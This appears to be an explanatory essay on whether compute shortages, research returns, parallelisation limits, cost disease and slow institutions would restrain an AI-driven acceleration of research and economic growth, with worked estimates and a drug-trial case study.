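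The proviso matters because AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, and people use it to build things they barely need. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the sample was tiny. A correction of that size lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Both the original and corrected estimates describe researchers' output, so the effect on research as a whole would be smaller if experimental compute is scarce.

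### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has argued that a shortage of compute could soon halt a software intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly accelerates progress by improving AI software without more hardware. Epoch had no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights on labour and compute, this value limits research to about six times its present speed. Progress would then slow again as the easy discoveries ran out.

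Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers but not the effect of making workers smarter. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Human firms take years to do this, but fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks.

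Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, given how much a lab could gain from better ideas and better-designed experiments. This is a judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that AI companies could achieve a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

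Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Davidson points out that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on a fixed amount of compute. But this does not help if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the lab's biggest training runs. The lab would use the better algorithms to make those runs more powerful too, and the experiments would have to keep up. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow.

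The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. But they also cite research showing that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in little ones. A lab that could run only small tests might have underrated it.

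In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in the labs themselves, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so changes in each lab's mix of compute and staff should show how well one replaces the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using raw compute, which would make the two easy to substitute. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a strict bottleneck.

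The answers conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs shifted their spending from staff towards compute. They seem to have been switching to a cheaper input if the input that matters is compute itself, but if it is large experiments, they seem to have been forced to spend more on something essential.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when experiments took about 90% of its research and development compute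 and final training runs only 10%.

Labs are also buying more chips, which Goldratt would call elevating the constraint. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which at Greenblatt's weights would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. But AIs that do research need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless total compute grows fast enough, this leaves less of it for experiments.

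### Why removing bottlenecks is not enough

Suppose AI did all the research and compute were no obstacle. Making the software twice as efficient would let a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the next doubling would also be harder to find, because the lab would already have made the easiest improvements. Which effect is larger depends on the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the returns are above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it gradually slows.

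Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

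However, two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. If the lab's compute stays fixed and the elasticity is 1, only labour's third of the returns remains, and all three central estimates fall below 1. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, they would range from about 0.7 to just over 1. At an elasticity of 1, adding labour can speed up research without limit, but the acceleration could still fail to sustain itself.

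Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI helps the next round of research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in software efficiency goes with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. Assuming returns to research of 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if that rise increases research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

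They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, as its survey suggests, their productivity rose about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

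This figure is generous because the survey probably overstates the gain and covers only labour. Greenblatt's weights would turn a fourfold gain in labour into about 5% more research per point. But 9% is an average, and the paper argues that recent models probably add more per point than early ones did. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it assumes that software efficiency triples each year. One estimate the paper cites is a tenfold yearly gain, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The calculation better supports the case for labs publishing the missing numbers than the claim that an acceleration is far off.

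### Limits on parallel work and tasks that AI cannot do

Most of these models assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing. In AI research, some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more. A million AI researchers would also need ways to divide the work and combine their findings. The usual forecasts hold if those methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or automation raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate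 indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely begun to study which case applies.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and choosing what to work on is the usual example. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge that could see how each session ended preferred the next step proposed by the company's Mythos Preview model 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

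*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold back progress. It adapts a growth model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which AI takes over tasks one by one. AI has to learn new tasks fast enough, and it has to become efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to run ever more AI researchers. Each process has its own returns to research, and the one with lower returns limits the pace of progress.

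To estimate the first, Tadepalli used METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Given how long research tasks typically take people, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to humans. The resulting returns are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of experiments could still prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

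## The whole economy: cost disease, slow institutions and the returns to intelligence

Most of what people buy is not software but things like housing, hospital care, food and transport. Even if AI companies automate their own research, AI may speed up the production of some of these much less than others. How much the whole economy gains depends partly on whether people can use more of what AI makes cheap in place of what it doesn't.

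### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises in some sectors but not in others, the slow sectors can hold back growth. Baumol and William Bowen's best-known example was a string quartet, which needs as many musicians and as many minutes to play Schubert as it ever did.

Imagine an economy that produces only televisions and concerts. A worker makes one television a day and a musician gives one concert a day, so the two cost the same. Better machines then let each factory worker make ten televisions a day. Factory wages rise, and concert halls have to match them or lose their musicians, so a concert now costs as much as ten televisions. If people still want one concert for every television, the share of spending that goes on concerts rises from 50% to 91%, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

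It also slows growth. A television and a concert together used to take two days of work and now take 1.1, so the economy can produce 82% more of both. A second tenfold improvement in the factories would cut the work to 1.01 days and raise output by only another 9%. However little work a television takes, output can never be more than double what it was at the start.

Journalist Arjun Ramani and AI researcher Zhengdong Wang describe the same pattern in real economies in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). Televisions and food have become cheaper, while health care and education, which are hard to make more efficient, take a growing share of income.

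### When AI makes some tasks free

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to tasks. In their model, production requires many tasks, and automation shifts some of them from people to machines. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

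Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if AI made some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks now take a share *s* of all spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output becomes

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as large. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, which is Amdahl's law again. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so free, unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Making half of all spending free would double output. Other elasticities give very different results:

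| Share of spending that becomes free | Output at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Published estimates for labour and capital mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks should be harder to substitute for one another than labour and capital are. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. But past data may be a poor guide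 to an economy with far more machine labour, as Davidson objected in the debate over AI research.

The formula also assumes that the supply of everything else stays the same. If the people and machines freed from half of the work could do the other half equally well, output would double again. But this extra gain would take time, because a laid-off accountant can't immediately start work as a nurse.

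### When machines can do everything

As long as some essential tasks need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building. The economy may still grow a great deal before then. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 20 times as large once the work that still needed people made up only 5% of what we spend on today.

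If machines can do every task, there is no such ceiling, because the economy can use its output to build machines that produce more output. Suppose it invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year to wear, and gets 40 cents of yearly output from each dollar of capital, as in Jones and Tonetti's starting figures. Its capital grows by 0.2 × 40% − 5% = 3% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each dollar, growth rises to 11%. Adding machines of the same quality keeps growth steady, but growth accelerates if the machines also keep improving. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the research that improves them.

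Jones and Tonetti also study an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth explodes then depends on how much new ideas raise output and how much extra output speeds up the search for ideas. Jones and Tonetti combine these two effects in one number, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode. The number is about 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, and about 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

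In the simulation based on all businesses, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2% a year. In the computer-industry version, growth is already 4.2% in 2020, about twice the historical average, and approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The historical figures behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated by which year, a step they call "heroic". From the answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the answers overstate the pace of automation twofold, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations are better evidence of how weak links could delay an acceleration than of how long the delay would be. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to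 Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner.

Jones (2026) also notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification and a 100-million-fold increase in desktop computing power. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. None of them could do every task, so the record is weak evidence about full automation. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth, but only after it has removed most of the weak links.

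### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects bottlenecks but predicts much faster progress, especially in medicine. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much each increase in intelligence would help, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five factors that could limit what smarter AI achieves:

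- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data: particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- Human constraints: these include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
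- The laws of physics: nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Amodei thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a quicker test on cells. He forecasts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei bases the forecast on his estimate that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many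 AI systems could pursue them at once, and Amodei guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as fast. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

This is a good argument that talent has been scarce in biology. But a tenfold increase in discoveries could move the constraint to the next stage, just as Expozay's moved from printing to sewing. In medicine, that stage is usually testing on patients. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators can approve a drug quickly when it works very well, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which they approved in nine months. He thinks a delay of about a year per drug would still allow a transformation within a decade.

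### One drug: rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find both the protein that the drug blocks and the drug itself. Getting from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the typical time at three to five years.

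After that stage, the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company's own schedule puts approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

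Zhavoronkov dates the discovery of the target protein to the end of 2019, so the whole process would take nearly 11 years. If the later stages had gone at the same pace, the process would have taken 1.5 to 3.5 years longer without AI, so AI would have made it about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Finding the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

Biology accounts for only part of the four years from first patient to planned approval. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year, but the company expects to spend 26 months recruiting its 320 patients. With about 50 hospitals and clinics taking part, each would recruit about one patient every four months. Adding more sites would speed up recruitment but cost more.

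A more effective drug would also shorten the trial. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the effect would need about a quarter as many. At the same pace, the company could recruit 80 patients in under seven months, although regulators might want more patients to check for rare side effects. Rentosertib therefore supports Amodei's explanation of why trials are slow, but it also shows that a drug discovered with AI can still be too weak to avoid a long trial.

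### Physical, regulatory and organisational limits

New technologies also take time to spread outside medicine, for various reasons that call for different remedies. Some of the reasons are physical. Ramani and Wang note in The Gradient that robots' fine motor control had improved much less than AI's handling of language, although housing, transport, manufacturing and health care all involve physical work. Better robots could ease this limit, but AI can't increase the supply of land.

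Regulation can hold back a technology that already works. In 1954 enthusiasts hoped that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Ramani and Wang add that regulation and complex physical processes slow change in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of American GDP.

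Organisations are slow to change even when the law allows it. Many of London's Underground trains still have well-paid drivers, decades after engineers developed ways to automate at least part of their work. Experts also know many things that nobody has written down for an AI to learn. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's economic effects will take decades, largely because organisations change slowly. It compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when firms redesigned whole factories around electric power.

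Some of Ramani and Wang's doubts about the technology itself now look mistaken. In 2023 they quoted a forecast that another tenfold increase in computing for AI would be impractical because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have since committed sums of that size. Their points about institutions depend less on how capable AI is, but organisations don't always take decades to change. Within about a year, the software company that doubled its pull requests relaxed its practice of having a person review every change. A hospital or a railway has stronger reasons to be cautious, because its mistakes can kill people.

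### Can AI get around the limits, or pay to remove them?

Jones and Tonetti list several economists who think explosive growth is possible, including Anton Korinek, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. These economists stress that AI could automate research as well as production, so today's weak links may not last. Cost disease also gives firms a reason to automate them. Suppose a machine that can do a cleaner's job costs $60,000 a year. A firm that pays each cleaner $40,000 will not buy it, but it will if rising productivity elsewhere pushes that wage to $70,000. A firm can earn more by automating a weak link that is harder to do without.

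Growth also provides money for the things that remain scarce. Cunningham, Ramani and colleagues model a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. The same money could pay for more trial sites, laboratories or robots. In a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks the essay describes can't be sped up or avoided.

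The reply is strongest over decades. Over a few years, money may not be enough. Data-centre companies, for example, have plenty of money but face long queues for grid connections and a shortage of transformers. Political limits can last even longer, since voters or regulators may refuse a change at any price. Cunningham and colleagues accept that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if AI research accelerates.

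### Modest gains so far

AI has not yet produced an obvious jump in productivity. Faster GDP growth would not be enough to show one either, because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone has used AI to produce more. (Money spent on imported equipment does not add to it.)

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast of less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Aghion and Simon Bunel's forecast of 0.7 points. Even the larger effect would be hard to detect in a single year, because productivity growth often changes by that much for other reasons.

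The modest gains so far are what slow diffusion would produce, but a rapid change could start with the same productivity figures. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026. If firms adopt it slowly, it might add about the same in each of the next two years. If its contribution doubles every year instead, it will add 0.8 points in 2029 and 3.2 points in 2031.
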